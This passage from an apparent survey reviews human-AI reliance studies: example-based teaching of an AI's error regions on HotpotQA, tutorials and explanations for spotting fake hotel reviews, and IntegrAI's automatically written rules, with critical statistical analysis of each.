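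2. The worker sees the correct answer and the AI's answer, which in this case is wrong.
3. The worker sees two contrasting examples that mark the edge of the region. A question about citric acid and clementines lies just inside it, and the AI gets it wrong. A question about an aquifer in Nebraska lies just outside, and the AI gets it right. Below them is a list of words typical of the region, including "shrubs", "species" and "genus".
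4. The worker writes a rule in their own words. The sample rule in the paper is "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers, but not on geology or geography." The worker's rules stay on the screen during the later test.

In the third stage, the worker is supposed to learn the radius. But a clementine differs from an aquifer in many ways, and the worker has to guess which difference matters. The researchers called this topic "plants", so even the sample rule, which mentions chemistry, doesn't quite match it.

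The captions could also mislead. According to the caption above the aquifer question, the AI is correct "for examples not as similar" as the clementine question. Taken literally, this means the AI is right about everything except plants and similar topics. Later examples showed that it was also wrong about films, among other topics.

### The experiment

Mozannar and colleagues grouped the passages by content and kept 11 clearly distinct topics: plants, musicians, films, hotels and casinos, writers, composers, video games, universities, football, other sports, and politics. They chose at random which topics the simulated AI would always get right and which it would always get wrong. Its wrong answers were plausible; if a question asked for a date, for instance, the AI gave an incorrect date.

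They recruited 150 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned 50 to each of three conditions. Everyone finished by answering 15 test questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven of them and wrong on eight.

The first group learned from nine examples picked by the greedy algorithm with $\alpha=1$, each from a different topic, so two topics were never taught. The algorithm had no information about which questions people found hard. Lacking this information had done great damage in the simulations, but it probably did little here, because if an AI is always right or always wrong on a topic, the best decision about whether to rely on it is the same for anyone who is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

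A second group learned from examples selected with LIME, an established method for estimating how much each word contributes to a model's prediction. These workers answered nine questions, received feedback and wrote lessons, then looked through nine more examples with the important words highlighted. They did not see contrasting examples or lists of typical words.

The third group had no teaching, but unlike the two taught groups, these workers could see the AI's answer during the test before deciding whether to use it.

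| | Greedy examples | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 when workers answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 when workers deferred | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions deferred | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |
| Minutes per question | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The AI alone scored 46.7. The researchers did not measure how well people would have done without it.

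Workers who learned from the greedy examples beat the LIME group by about five points overall, but the two groups differed in more than the choice of examples. The contrasting pairs and word lists might explain the gap even if the algorithm's selection were no better than LIME's.

### A gain and a loss that cancel

Compared with the untaught group, the greedy group scored ten points higher when answering themselves and seven points lower when deferring. Overall, the two groups were almost level. The overall score is an average of the other two scores, weighted by how often people deferred:

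$$\text{greedy examples: } 0.552\times 50.7+0.448\times 67.6\approx 58.3$$

$$\text{no teaching: } 0.489\times 57.8+0.511\times 57.6\approx 57.7$$

Both results match the reported scores to within rounding. At the two groups' average deferral rate of about 52%, the ten-point gain applies to 48% of the questions and adds 4.8 points to the overall score. The seven-point loss applies to the other 52% and offsets 3.7 of those points. The greedy group also deferred more often, and deferred answers were worse on average, which subtracts another 0.5. This leaves an advantage of 0.6 points, far smaller than the margin of error of 3.4 points on each group's score.

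Even that margin is probably too small. It is about what one would expect from 750 independent answers per group, but the answers came from 50 people who each gave 15, and a careful worker tends to be careful throughout. The ten-point gain would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for this. The seven-point loss might not, because it is only just significant without the correction.

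The F1 score on deferred questions is the most direct measure of what people knew about the AI. The AI's score of 46.7 is seven out of 15, so its wrong answers earned no partial credit, and the F1 on deferred questions is the percentage that the AI answered correctly. The greedy group scored 50.7, compared with an average of 46.7 for someone who deferred at random and 100 for someone who knew the error boundary.

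From these figures one can also work out how often people deferred when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| | Deferred when the AI was right | Deferred when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy examples | 60% | 51% |
| LIME examples | 47% | 44% |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 61% | 39% |

Workers who saw the greedy examples seem to have learned something about the AI's errors, since they deferred to it somewhat more often when it was right. But they still deferred on half of the questions it got wrong.

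### The visible answers

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that teaching helped people recognize when to answer for themselves, but not when to defer. The comparison behind this conclusion has a problem, because the untaught group, unlike the greedy group, had no training and could also see the AI's answers.

Seeing an answer helps people judge it. A worker who reads that *Callirhoe* is native to more continents can check this against the passage, while one who sees only a button must rely on what they know about the AI and plants. The greedy group matched the untaught group despite this disadvantage, which suggests the training helped.

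Showing the AI's answers also changes which questions count as deferred. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that some untaught workers found the answer themselves, saw that the AI agreed and pressed the button because it was quicker than highlighting the text. This would raise their score on deferred questions even if they had no skill in judging the AI. It would also lower their score on the questions they answered themselves, so it could explain part of the ten-point gain as well as the seven-point loss.

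A made-up worker, Nina, shows how large the effect could be. She never trusts the AI, which gets ten of her 20 questions right. She knows the answers to six of those ten and to six of the others. If she can't see the AI's answers, she answers every question herself and scores 60%. If she can see them, she presses the button to defer on the six questions that she and the AI both get right. She then scores 100% on the deferred questions and 43% on the remaining 14. Her total is still 12 correct answers, and she knows no more about the AI than before.

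The researchers had good reason to hide the AI's answers from the taught groups, because workers who see an answer might press the button either because they trust the AI or only because they agree with it. But the experiment needed a fourth group, with no teaching and no visible answers, to isolate the effect of the training.

The LIME group is a cleaner comparison for the greedy group, because neither taught group could see the AI's answers. The greedy group still did much better when answering questions themselves, scoring 67.6 to the LIME group's 56.9. Practice alone can't easily explain the difference, since both groups had answered nine questions with feedback.

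It is less clear that the advantage came from knowing the AI better. The researchers chose the AI's good and bad topics at random, so the questions it got wrong were not systematically easier for people. A worker who kept exactly those questions would have no reason to score higher on them than on the rest. People raise their score on the questions they keep by answering more carefully or by keeping the ones they find easy. With only 11 topics, however, the AI's bad ones could have been easier by chance. The topics did vary in difficulty. On the two that the greedy group had not been taught, those workers scored 96 when they answered the questions themselves.

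### Did accurate lessons help?

Because the simulated AI failed by topic, Mozannar and colleagues could count a lesson as correct if the worker accurately named a topic the AI was good or bad at. They graded the workers' written lessons without looking at the test scores. In the greedy group, 25 of the 50 workers consistently wrote accurate lessons, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. One of them wrote that the AI struggled with "multi-faceted questions about continental species". The other 11 wrote irrelevant lessons, such as "I understood AI is good at answering".

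In the LIME group, only 14 of 50 workers wrote accurate lessons. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and because workers were randomly assigned to groups, it is good evidence that the greedy group's training made the pattern easier to find. This result is the clearest success in the experiment.

Whether finding the pattern improved people's decisions is another matter. The abstract of the paper says that performance improves when workers draw the right lessons, while the results section says only that accurate lessons "might predict" better performance. These are the scores:

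| | Greedy, accurate lessons | Greedy, other lessons | LIME, accurate lessons | LIME, other lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 62.8 | 53.5 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| F1 when workers answered themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| F1 when workers deferred | 53.4 | 50.0 | 44.6 | 49.9 |

In the greedy group, workers who wrote accurate lessons scored nine points higher overall. But the experiment did not randomize who wrote accurate lessons. Attentive readers are more likely both to work out the topic of a teaching example from the list of typical words and to answer a difficult question correctly, so they would do better in the test even if the lessons were useless.

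The split between question types favours this explanation. If accurate lessons improved people's judgement of the AI, the difference should be clearest on questions where people deferred to it. On those questions the difference was only 3.4 points, and each score had a margin of error of almost seven points. Most of the nine-point difference came from questions that people answered themselves.

In the LIME group, workers who wrote accurate lessons scored 70.0 when answering questions themselves, compared with 53.7 for the others. Yet when they deferred to the AI, it was right only 44.6% of the time, slightly less often than if they had deferred at random. This figure is imprecise because it comes from only 14 people, but it doesn't suggest that they used their lessons.

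People who knew the rules often broke them. Even in the greedy group, participants with accurate lessons let the AI answer nearly half of the questions it got wrong, although their own rules were on the screen beside the passage. Mozannar and colleagues also remark that people can misapply a rule they know and can see.

They don't establish why. Pressing the button takes less effort than finding an answer in two dense paragraphs, so some workers may have deferred to save time. Others may have failed to see which rule applied, since a passage about a composer who wrote for films could belong to either of two topics and the screen did not name the topic. Han and colleagues suspect the same problem in their translation task. Some workers may also have found the question impossible because a sentence was missing, and preferred a probably wrong answer to none.

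Researchers could test whether accurate lessons help by giving correct rules to a random half of the workers. People would then not need to discover the rules themselves. The same group later built a system that writes the rules automatically.

The underlying model predicts that people fall back on old habits when a case resembles none of the examples. The greedy group's training left out two topics, which allows a weak test of this prediction. When these workers deferred to the AI, it was right 51% of the time on topics they had been taught and 43% of the time on the other two. The untaught group showed almost no such difference. This fits the prediction, but the 43% figure has a margin of error of 17 points.

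### Real models and their errors

Mozannar and colleagues originally examined a real AI, SAE-large, one of the better question-answering models of the time, which scored about 83 on the unaltered paragraphs. They looked for kinds of questions on which it did unusually badly. They divided the questions into 15 topics and found none on which its performance clearly differed from the rest. It did worse on questions about what two people or things have "in common" and on those beginning with "why", but "why" questions were rare.

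They therefore simulated an AI with large, simple regions of error, which allowed them to grade the lessons. But this meant testing their method on a kind of error boundary that they had looked for in a real model and failed to find. They expect the selection algorithm to work for real models too, but acknowledge that people might need better descriptions of each region. That could be difficult, since half of the workers failed to describe regions as simple as "plants" and "films".

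Current models make far fewer mistakes on this kind of task. *ResearchQA* (2026) tested eight systems on questions about scientific papers and found that questions answerable from a single passage had become easy. Among the ordinary questions, multi-hop ones were the hardest, but the systems still averaged between 4.4 and 5.0 on a five-point scale for factual accuracy. They were less reliable at citing the right source, scoring between 0.44 and 0.82 out of 1.

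Deleting a sentence may no longer make the task much harder for an AI either. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, caution that a model can answer such questions from facts it has memorized, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it used the passage. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) reports that a language model often guessed when given HotpotQA questions without the necessary information, despite instructions to rely only on what it had. A reader can't easily tell whether a fluent answer came from the text, from memory or from a guess.

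Some weaknesses do follow a pattern that people could learn. Barati and colleagues translated the question and paragraphs of each HotpotQA item into a mixture of 24 languages. The three models they tested scored 10 to 16 points lower when none of the relevant paragraphs was in the question's language than when some were. A worker could apply the rule "check the answer if the sources are in another language" at a glance, but not a rule that depends on a boundary between composers and musicians.

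As models improve, people also gain less from knowing where they fail. If an AI answers 95% of questions correctly and a person alone answers 60%, knowing exactly when the AI is wrong raises expected accuracy from 95% to 98%. At that level, flaws in the questions start to matter. Yang and colleagues judged that about 2% of their test questions had no answer in the text, so some of the remaining errors that a trainee would study may be mistakes in the dataset.

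## Teaching the signs of a fake review

Knowing where an AI errs is less useful as the AI improves, but a model that does a task much better than people might be able to teach them the task. Lai and colleagues tried this with fake hotel reviews. Their simpler model classified 86.3% of new reviews correctly, while people without help did little better than chance.

They contrast this task with recognizing objects in photographs, where models learn from people's labels and people need little help. Whether a review is fake depends on whether the writer stayed at the hotel, which readers cannot see, so a model may find clues that people have never noticed. Three experiments, with 1,440 online workers in all, tested whether people could learn to use those clues.

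### Where the reviews came from

For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues needed reviews they knew were fake, so they paid 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to write one. They gave each writer the name and website of one of 20 Chicago hotels and asked them to imagine that they worked in its marketing department and that their boss wanted a flattering review written as if by a guest.

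For comparison, the researchers collected 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They kept only five-star reviews in English of at least 150 characters, and dropped those by first-time reviewers, which they thought were more likely to be spam. They then picked 400 of the remaining 2,124 that matched the fakes in length.

In *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam*, Ott, Cardie and Hancock later added fake negative reviews, of the kind a hotel might use to slander a competitor. The collection now has 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews. The 400 genuine negative reviews came from six sites, including Expedia and Yelp, according to the catalogue entry *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022), though researchers often describe all the genuine reviews as coming from TripAdvisor.

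People find the fakes convincing. Three undergraduates judged 160 of the positive reviews and were right about 62%, 57% and 53% of them. All three tended to call reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12% fake, although half were. Ott and colleagues' best classifier was right 89.8% of the time on hotels that were not in its training data.

### Why "Chicago" counts against a review

In that classifier, "chicago" was the strongest sign of a fake review, followed by others such as "my", "luxury", "vacation" and "husband". Signs of a genuine review included "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small", as well as brackets and dollar signs. Someone who has only seen a hotel's website doesn't know how small the bathroom is, so they name the city and write about their husband and their holiday instead. Ott and colleagues connect this with research in which liars had trouble inventing spatial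 details.

Some of the clues contradict earlier research on lying, because the signs of a lie depend on what the liar is trying to do. Liars in other studies said "I" less often than truthful people, but the writers of fake hotel reviews said it more often, perhaps to stress that they had really been there. Lies also tend to contain more negative words, but the fake reviews contained fewer because the writers' job was to praise the hotel.

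The signs also depend on the setting. Lai and colleagues point out that a real traveller might mention "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel to compare it with another trip. A word-based classifier trained on reviews of the Chicago hotels still works fairly well on reviews of New York hotels, but it does only slightly better than chance on reviews of doctors.

### Fakes on real websites

Paid strangers wrote the fake reviews in this collection, each taking half an hour or less to invent a stay. On a real website, the writer of a fake might be the hotel's manager, who knows the hotel in detail. Some of the "genuine" reviews could also be fake, since nobody checked whether the writers had stayed. Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues (2020) note in *Fake opinion detection* that it is normally impossible to know whether an online review is genuine, which is why researchers often combine supposedly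 truthful reviews with fakes they commission.

The text alone is also not always enough to identify a fake review. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, mention the case of a spammer who copies a real guest's review word for word. No reader or model could tell the copy from the original by its wording.

Language models make the clues even less reliable. All the reviews in the collection date from 2013 or earlier, and the clues come from the way people imagine a hotel they haven't visited. A hotel owner can now give a language model a floor plan and ask for a review that mentions the slow lift and the cramped shower. A real guest can ask the same model to tidy up an honest review. Neither concrete detail nor machine-like prose would then indicate whether the reviewer had stayed at the hotel. A tutorial based on the 2011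 fakes could even make people worse at spotting generated fakes, by teaching them to trust spatial detail.

### What the tutorials contained

Lai and colleagues used 80% of the reviews to train their models and kept 320 for testing. Their simpler model was linear, which means that it gives each word $j$ a fixed weight $w_j$ and adds up the weights of the words in a review:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

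Here $x_j$ indicates whether word $j$ is present, and $b$ is a constant. If positive weights stand for "genuine", the model classifies a review as genuine when the score is above zero. To explain a prediction, the researchers highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, in green if they counted towards "genuine" and in red if towards "fake". A darker shade meant a larger weight.

One tutorial was a list of six guidelines that the researchers took from published studies of the reviews. Participants had to keep the list on the screen for at least 30 seconds. According to the list, fake reviews dwell on things outside the hotel, are more emotional, and contain more verbs, superlatives and phrases like "what a lovely day", while genuine reviews are more concrete, especially about spatial details.

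The other tutorials used ten example reviews. For each one, the participant decided whether it was genuine, then saw the right answer, the model's answer and the coloured words. In one fake review, the red words were "ask", "back", "be", "chicago", "I", "my" and "will", and the green ones were "on", "that" and "very". The guidelines would help a reader understand why "chicago" suggests a fake, but not why "very" suggests a real guest.

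### Choosing the ten examples

The researchers compared three ways of picking the examples. The simplest was to pick them at random.

An existing method called SP-LIME picks reviews that together cover as many important words as possible. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of word $j$'s weight in review $i$, or zero if the word is not one of the ten highlighted there. The word's overall importance is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

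Frequency counts for a lot in this formula. A word with a weight of 1 in each of 100 reviews has an importance of 10, while a word with a weight of 4 in only four reviews has an importance of 4. SP-LIME then looks for the set $S$ of at most ten reviews that maximizes

$$\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some review } i \in S \text{ has } W_{ij}>0\big]\, I_j$$

The bracket equals 1 if at least one chosen review highlights the word and 0 otherwise, so highlighting the same word in a second review adds nothing.

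Lai and colleagues devised the third method, spaced repetition, from educational research in which people remember things better if they meet them again after a gap. It chooses the reviews and their order to maximize

$$\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\max\{k: W_{kj}>0\} - \min\{k: W_{kj}>0\} \geq 3\big]\, I_j$$

where $k$ is a review's position in the sequence. A word counts only if it is highlighted in two reviews at least three places apart. "Bathroom" would count if it appeared in the second and fifth reviews, but not if it appeared only in the second and fourth.

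Repetition reduces coverage, because ten reviews with ten highlighted words each have room for 100 different words, but for at most 50 if every word has to appear twice. It also removes a mathematical guarantee. Coverage in SP-LIME has diminishing returns as reviews are added, so a greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage, as with the teaching algorithm of Mozannar and colleagues. Under spaced repetition, the first review containing a word adds nothing for that word and a later one adds its full importance, so returns can increase and the proof no longer applies.

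Neither formula considers whether a reader could understand why a word matters.

### Accuracy after a tutorial

In the first experiment, 480 people each judged 20 reviews without any help. Eighty had no tutorial, and the others had one of five. Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis, gives the results for each group:

| Tutorial | Accuracy | Found it useful | Average session (minutes) |
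|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – | 10.0 |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% | 14.5 |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% | 17.9 |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% | 18.1 |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9% | 65.0% | 19.4 |
| Guidelines and spaced repetition | 59.2% | 90.0% | 18.6 |

Before collecting the data, the researchers preregistered five predictions. They expected every tutorial to help, examples to help more than guidelines, selected examples more than random ones, spaced repetition more than SP-LIME, and the combination most of all. Only the first prediction received any support, and the improvement was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the random examples.

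On average, the tutorials raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in 20. The differences between the tutorials may be due to chance. With 1,600 answers per group, two groups would need to differ by about 3.4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and the largest difference between tutorials was 3.1. Careful selection might slightly help or harm. The guidelines are the most practical choice, since they took the least time and no other tutorial clearly did better.

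People's opinions of the training did not reliably reflect how much they had learned. They rated the random examples least useful, but those examples led to the highest accuracy. The combined tutorial pleased 90% of its users, but its improvement over no training was not statistically significant.

### What people remembered

Before the large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering students complete a tutorial and then judge 20 reviews, explaining each decision aloud. These sessions suggest why the gains were so small.

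Seven of the 12 students who saw selected examples relied on memorized words. One recited that "My husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive, but could not find "a rhyme or reason" for it. All 12 were confused about why the model had highlighted particular words, and many made up reasons to help them remember. A few worked out something close to the guidelines without seeing them, such as that fake reviews contain nothing specific. Others invented theories. One student thought that nobody would bother to write a genuine review of more than five lines.

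Memorizing a list of words doesn't help people much, because the model adds up the weights of all the words in a review. A person who remembers only "Chicago" and "my" can't use them to judge a review that contains neither word, and doesn't know how to weigh them against "bathroom" in a review that contains all three.

All eight students who read the guidelines remembered and used a couple of them, but several complained that there were too many to keep in mind and wanted to consult them during the test. The researchers allowed this in one condition of the second experiment, and it brought no improvement. But participants in that condition also saw coloured words and the model's prediction, so they may have had little use for the guidelines.

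Lai and colleagues conclude that tutorials need to explain why a word is informative. They suggest asking people to propose theories and test them against the model, for instance by deleting a word to see whether the prediction changes. Their advice seems sensible, although the combined tutorial, which gave both the words and some general reasons, did no better than either alone. Its users had to work out for themselves which reason applied to which word, and that may have been too much to do in a few minutes. Lai and colleagues also accept that the task may be too hard for a short tutorial.

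### Help during the test

In the second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial and then judged reviews with different amounts of real-time assistance:

| Help on the screen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Important words highlighted in blue | 57.8% |
| Important words highlighted in red and green | 70.7% |
| Red and green highlights, model's prediction | 72.3% |
| The same, with guidelines on request | 70.5% |
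| The same, with guidelines and a statement that the model is about 86% accurate | 74.0% |

Knowing which words mattered helped people only if they also knew whether each word suggested a real or a fake review. Adding colours to show this raised accuracy by 13 points, and nothing the researchers added after that made a statistically significant difference.

People did almost as well with coloured words alone as they did when they were also shown the model's answer, which Lai and colleagues see as good news for human independence. But a linear model's prediction depends largely on whether the red or the green words outweigh the others, so a reader can often guess it from the colours at a glance. In their earlier study, Lai and Tan avoided showing which answer each word supported because that would reveal the prediction. Adding the prediction may have made little difference because people had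 already worked it out.

Anyone who always went with the dominant colour would probably have scored much closer to the model's 86%, so some participants must have used the colours in another way or ignored them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 13-point gain came from reading the reviews more intelligently and how much from following the model's implied prediction.

The earlier study is also a useful comparison because its only tutorial was three practice reviews. Lai and Tan used the same collection of reviews and a similar linear model, which was 87% accurate. People without help were right 51.1% of the time. Those who saw the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time, or 72.5% if the important words were also highlighted in shades of blue. Those who saw the prediction and a statement of the model's accuracy reached 74.6%, slightly above the best result after a full tutorial.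 The participants and displays differed, so we can't determine what the tutorial added by comparing the two studies, but it evidently didn't raise the highest accuracy people reached with the model's help.

### Overruling a model that is usually right

Everyone who saw the model's predictions in the second experiment would have done better by accepting all of them, unless they could pick out its errors. Lai reports how often they followed a prediction:

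| Help on the screen | Followed when the model was right | Followed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights and prediction | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with guidelines | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, with guidelines and accuracy statement | 80.7% | 70.5% |

People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But the model was right so often that they still overruled more correct predictions than wrong ones. In every 100 reviews, the model was right about 86 and wrong about 14. People who saw only the highlights and the prediction corrected about 5 of the 14 errors and overruled about 19 of the 86 correct answers. This left them with 72 right, 14 fewer than if they had accepted every prediction. Had they overruled the same number of predictions at random, they would have had about 68 right, so their judgement added about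 four correct answers.

Stating the model's accuracy made people follow the model more, which improved their scores. They rejected about 17 correct answers instead of 19, but they also corrected only 4 errors instead of 5. Their scores rose even though, by the standard of appropriate reliance, they had become slightly worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

The tutorial had not shown them any of the model's errors. (Other researchers later used the reviews to test debugging exercises and descriptions of a model's errors.)

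People also follow a model for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In the study by Lai and Tan, whose data other researchers reanalysed in 2026, participants followed the predictions more often when the screen highlighted random words. They also followed them more often when they read that the model was only 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. This second effect disappeared when participants also read that 50% meant being correct 5 times out of 10.

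Yet people underuse even AI systems that they know to be good. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could hand decisions to an AI of their choice in three tasks, one of which used hotel reviews. Even with full information about every system's quality, they handed only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

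With coloured highlights, 26 of 320 people (8.1%) scored higher than the model on the same 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that people and AI together might come to outperform AI alone. However, scores on only 20 reviews depend heavily on luck. If all participants had corrected the model's errors and overruled its correct answers at the average rates of those who saw the highlights and the prediction, about 5% of them would have beaten the model by chance. A few people may have been truly better than the model, but identifying them would take a longer test.

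### A simple model and a complex one

The linear model is easy to explain, but more complex models are often more accurate. In the third experiment, Lai and colleagues compared it with BERT, a neural network that takes into account how words relate to each other. BERT classified 90.9% of the test reviews correctly. All 480 participants saw highlighted words during the test but no predictions. Half first had a tutorial of ten spaced-repetition examples.

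The researchers derived BERT's highlights in two ways. One used its "attention" values, internal numbers that indicate how strongly the network connects different words. These are never negative, so the highlights had only one colour. The other used LIME, which approximates the network's behaviour around a single review with a simple linear model. That model's weights can be positive or negative, so the highlights could be red and green.

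| Source of the highlights | No tutorial | Tutorial | Found tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 64.1% | 72.8% | 85.0% |
| BERT, attention | 54.1% | 58.2% | 47.5% |
| BERT, LIME | 59.2% | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Training helped with all three, and because it was assigned at random, this is the best evidence in the study that a tutorial makes a difference. The gain with the linear model was 8.7 points, compared with only 3.3 from the same kind of tutorial in the first experiment, where participants had no highlights during the test.

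The contrast suggests that people learned how to use the highlights more than how to judge reviews. During the tutorial, they saw the right answer beside the coloured words ten times, and the model was right every time. Someone could learn nothing new about fake reviews from this but come to believe, with good reason, that following the highlights helps. To check this, researchers would have to remove the highlights after such a tutorial and test people again, which this experiment did not do.

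People learned less from BERT than from the linear model, even though BERT was more accurate. Part of the reason is colour. BERT's attention highlights don't show whether a word suggests a real or a fake review, and the linear model's highlights were just as unhelpful when they were all blue. Explaining BERT with LIME makes the comparison fairer, but people trained with the linear model still scored almost eight points higher. The linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, so "chicago" is always red and a learner can get used to it. BERT can treat a word differently depending on its context, and LIME only approximates what BERT does, so its reasons are harder to follow.

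### Explanations as arguments

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, tried to give people better reasons for a model's predictions. Their model looks for patterns of words, which can interact. For instance, "better" is a positive word, but putting "nothing" in front of it can change its meaning. A list of separate weights doesn't show these interactions. Their method, AXPLR, treats each pattern as an argument for "genuine" or "fake" that can support or attack other arguments, and shows how strong each argument is after accounting for the others.

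They tested it on 100 people and the same collection of reviews. Each person judged ten reviews, went through a ten-example tutorial, and then judged the original ten again, once without help and once with explanations but no predictions. Twenty-five people saw each kind of explanation. Scores are out of ten:

| Explanations | Before tutorial | After, without help | After, with explanations | Model alone |
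|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words from a linear model | 5.68 | 5.12 | 6.56 | 9.40 |
| Separate patterns | 5.64 | 5.68 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, main arguments only | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.56 | 8.20 |
| AXPLR, with expandable arguments | 5.24 | 5.44 | 6.76 | 8.20 |

The average was 5.5 both before and after the tutorial. Explanations on the screen raised it to 6.6, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference.

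The design may have hidden some learning. Participants saw their earlier answers when they judged the reviews again, which could have encouraged them to repeat those answers. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a true gain of up to about four percentage points. The tutorials of Lai and colleagues had an average effect of 4.6 points without help, so the two studies' results are closer than they seem.

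Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also asked participants how they had recognized the fakes. Some who had seen patterns gave fairly subtle answers, for example that "my" and "I" appeared close together. One person in the single-word group, who got eight out of ten right with the explanations, said they had called a review deceptive "If it has more red than green."

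## Describing or demonstrating the AI's weaknesses

Teaching by example leaves people to work out the pattern in an AI's errors themselves. In the passage experiment, half of the workers who saw the best examples failed to find it. A teacher could instead state the pattern, or let people examine some of the AI's failures before they rely on it.

### Rules written by a language model

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built IntegrAI, a system that looks for situations where people trust an AI too much or too little and writes a rule for each. They automated the rule writing because of the result of the passage experiment, which two of them had also worked on.

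The system starts from data on untrained people. For each case, it needs the right answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gives alone, and whether a person who can see the AI's answer uses it. It then represents each case as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together. For photographs, the space also contains written descriptions, so images that lie near each other are likely to share a description.

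A region $N$ consists of the points within some distance of a centre. IntegrAI searches for the region and the instruction $r$ ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") that would prevent the most mistakes:

$$G(N,r)=\sum_{i\in N}\big[\text{loss on case } i \text{ from present habits}-\text{loss on case } i \text{ from following } r\big]$$

Suppose people who trust the AI get 40 of 100 night-time highway images wrong but would get only 25 wrong by themselves. The rule "ignore the AI on highways at night" then has a gain of 15. If people already ignored the AI on such images, the gain would be zero, however often the AI was wrong. A region can't be too small or too large, and the same instruction must be right for most cases in it. After finding one region, the system searches for the next one as if people will follow that region's rule.

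A language model then describes the region by reading captions for 15 random cases inside it and five outside, and summarizing what sets the first group apart. The system finds two counterexamples, the outside case that fits the summary best and the inside case that fits it worst, adds them to the lists and has the model summarize again. For a region of empty highways at night, the first summary left out the lack of traffic, because captions mention cars only when there are some. The system then found a busy city street as a counterexample, and two rounds later the summary read "a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

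Trainees first read a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of case. They then take one lesson per region. In each lesson, they judge an example while seeing the AI's answer, learn whether they and the AI were right, read the rule, and browse more examples from the same region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### Blurred traffic lights

In the first experiment, people decided whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. They could see the prediction of a real object-detection model. Each of the four groups had 50 people, and each person judged 20 images per condition. One group judged images both alone and with the AI. Another was trained first, then judged images both with and without recommendations. A recommendation was a rule that appeared beside the prediction whenever an image was in one of the regions.

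| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| With AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| With AI, lessons with rules | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| With AI, lessons with rules, recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| With AI, practice examples without rules | 80.4% | 6.8 |
| With AI, recommendations but no lessons | 81.4% | 8.7 |

Only the lessons with rules significantly improved accuracy over using the AI without lessons, by 5.4 percentage points. The group that took them also did better than either the AI alone or people alone, a rare case of complementary performance, although the people who worked alone had not had the same practice.

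It is doubtful that the rules caused the improvement. Mozannar and colleagues point out that practice without rules, on examples selected by another method, did not raise accuracy significantly. But the group with rules scored only 2.2 points higher than the group without them, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the difference may be due to chance.

The rules were also too vague to be much use. One covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which describes almost any photograph taken from a car. Part of the card was no more helpful, because it gave the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, and a trainee who knew which kind she was looking at wouldn't need the AI. The lessons included feedback and many examples, so people may simply have learned what a blurred traffic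 light looks like. Testing them without the AI after training would have helped to show whether they had.

### Exam questions

The second experiment used multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The AI, GPT-3.5, gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The rules were clearer this time, such as one about "psychology and neuroscience". Participants had seven lessons and answered 15 questions per condition. The three groups apparently had 50 people each again.

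| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72.9% | – |
| People alone | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| With AI, no lessons | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| With AI, lessons with rules | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| With AI, lessons with rules, recommendations | 73.7% | 22.9 |
| With AI, recommendations but no lessons | 69.8% | 29.5 |

The lessons made no difference. The researchers suggest that people could improve little on the AI's answers, because it was 20 points more accurate than they were, and that the uncertainty often expressed in its explanations already served as a warning. Another likely reason is the card, which everyone had read, including the people without lessons. It listed GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject, from 42% on global facts to 86% on psychology and sociology. The "untrained" group therefore already knew much of the error boundary, and the experiment measured only what the lessons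 added to the card.

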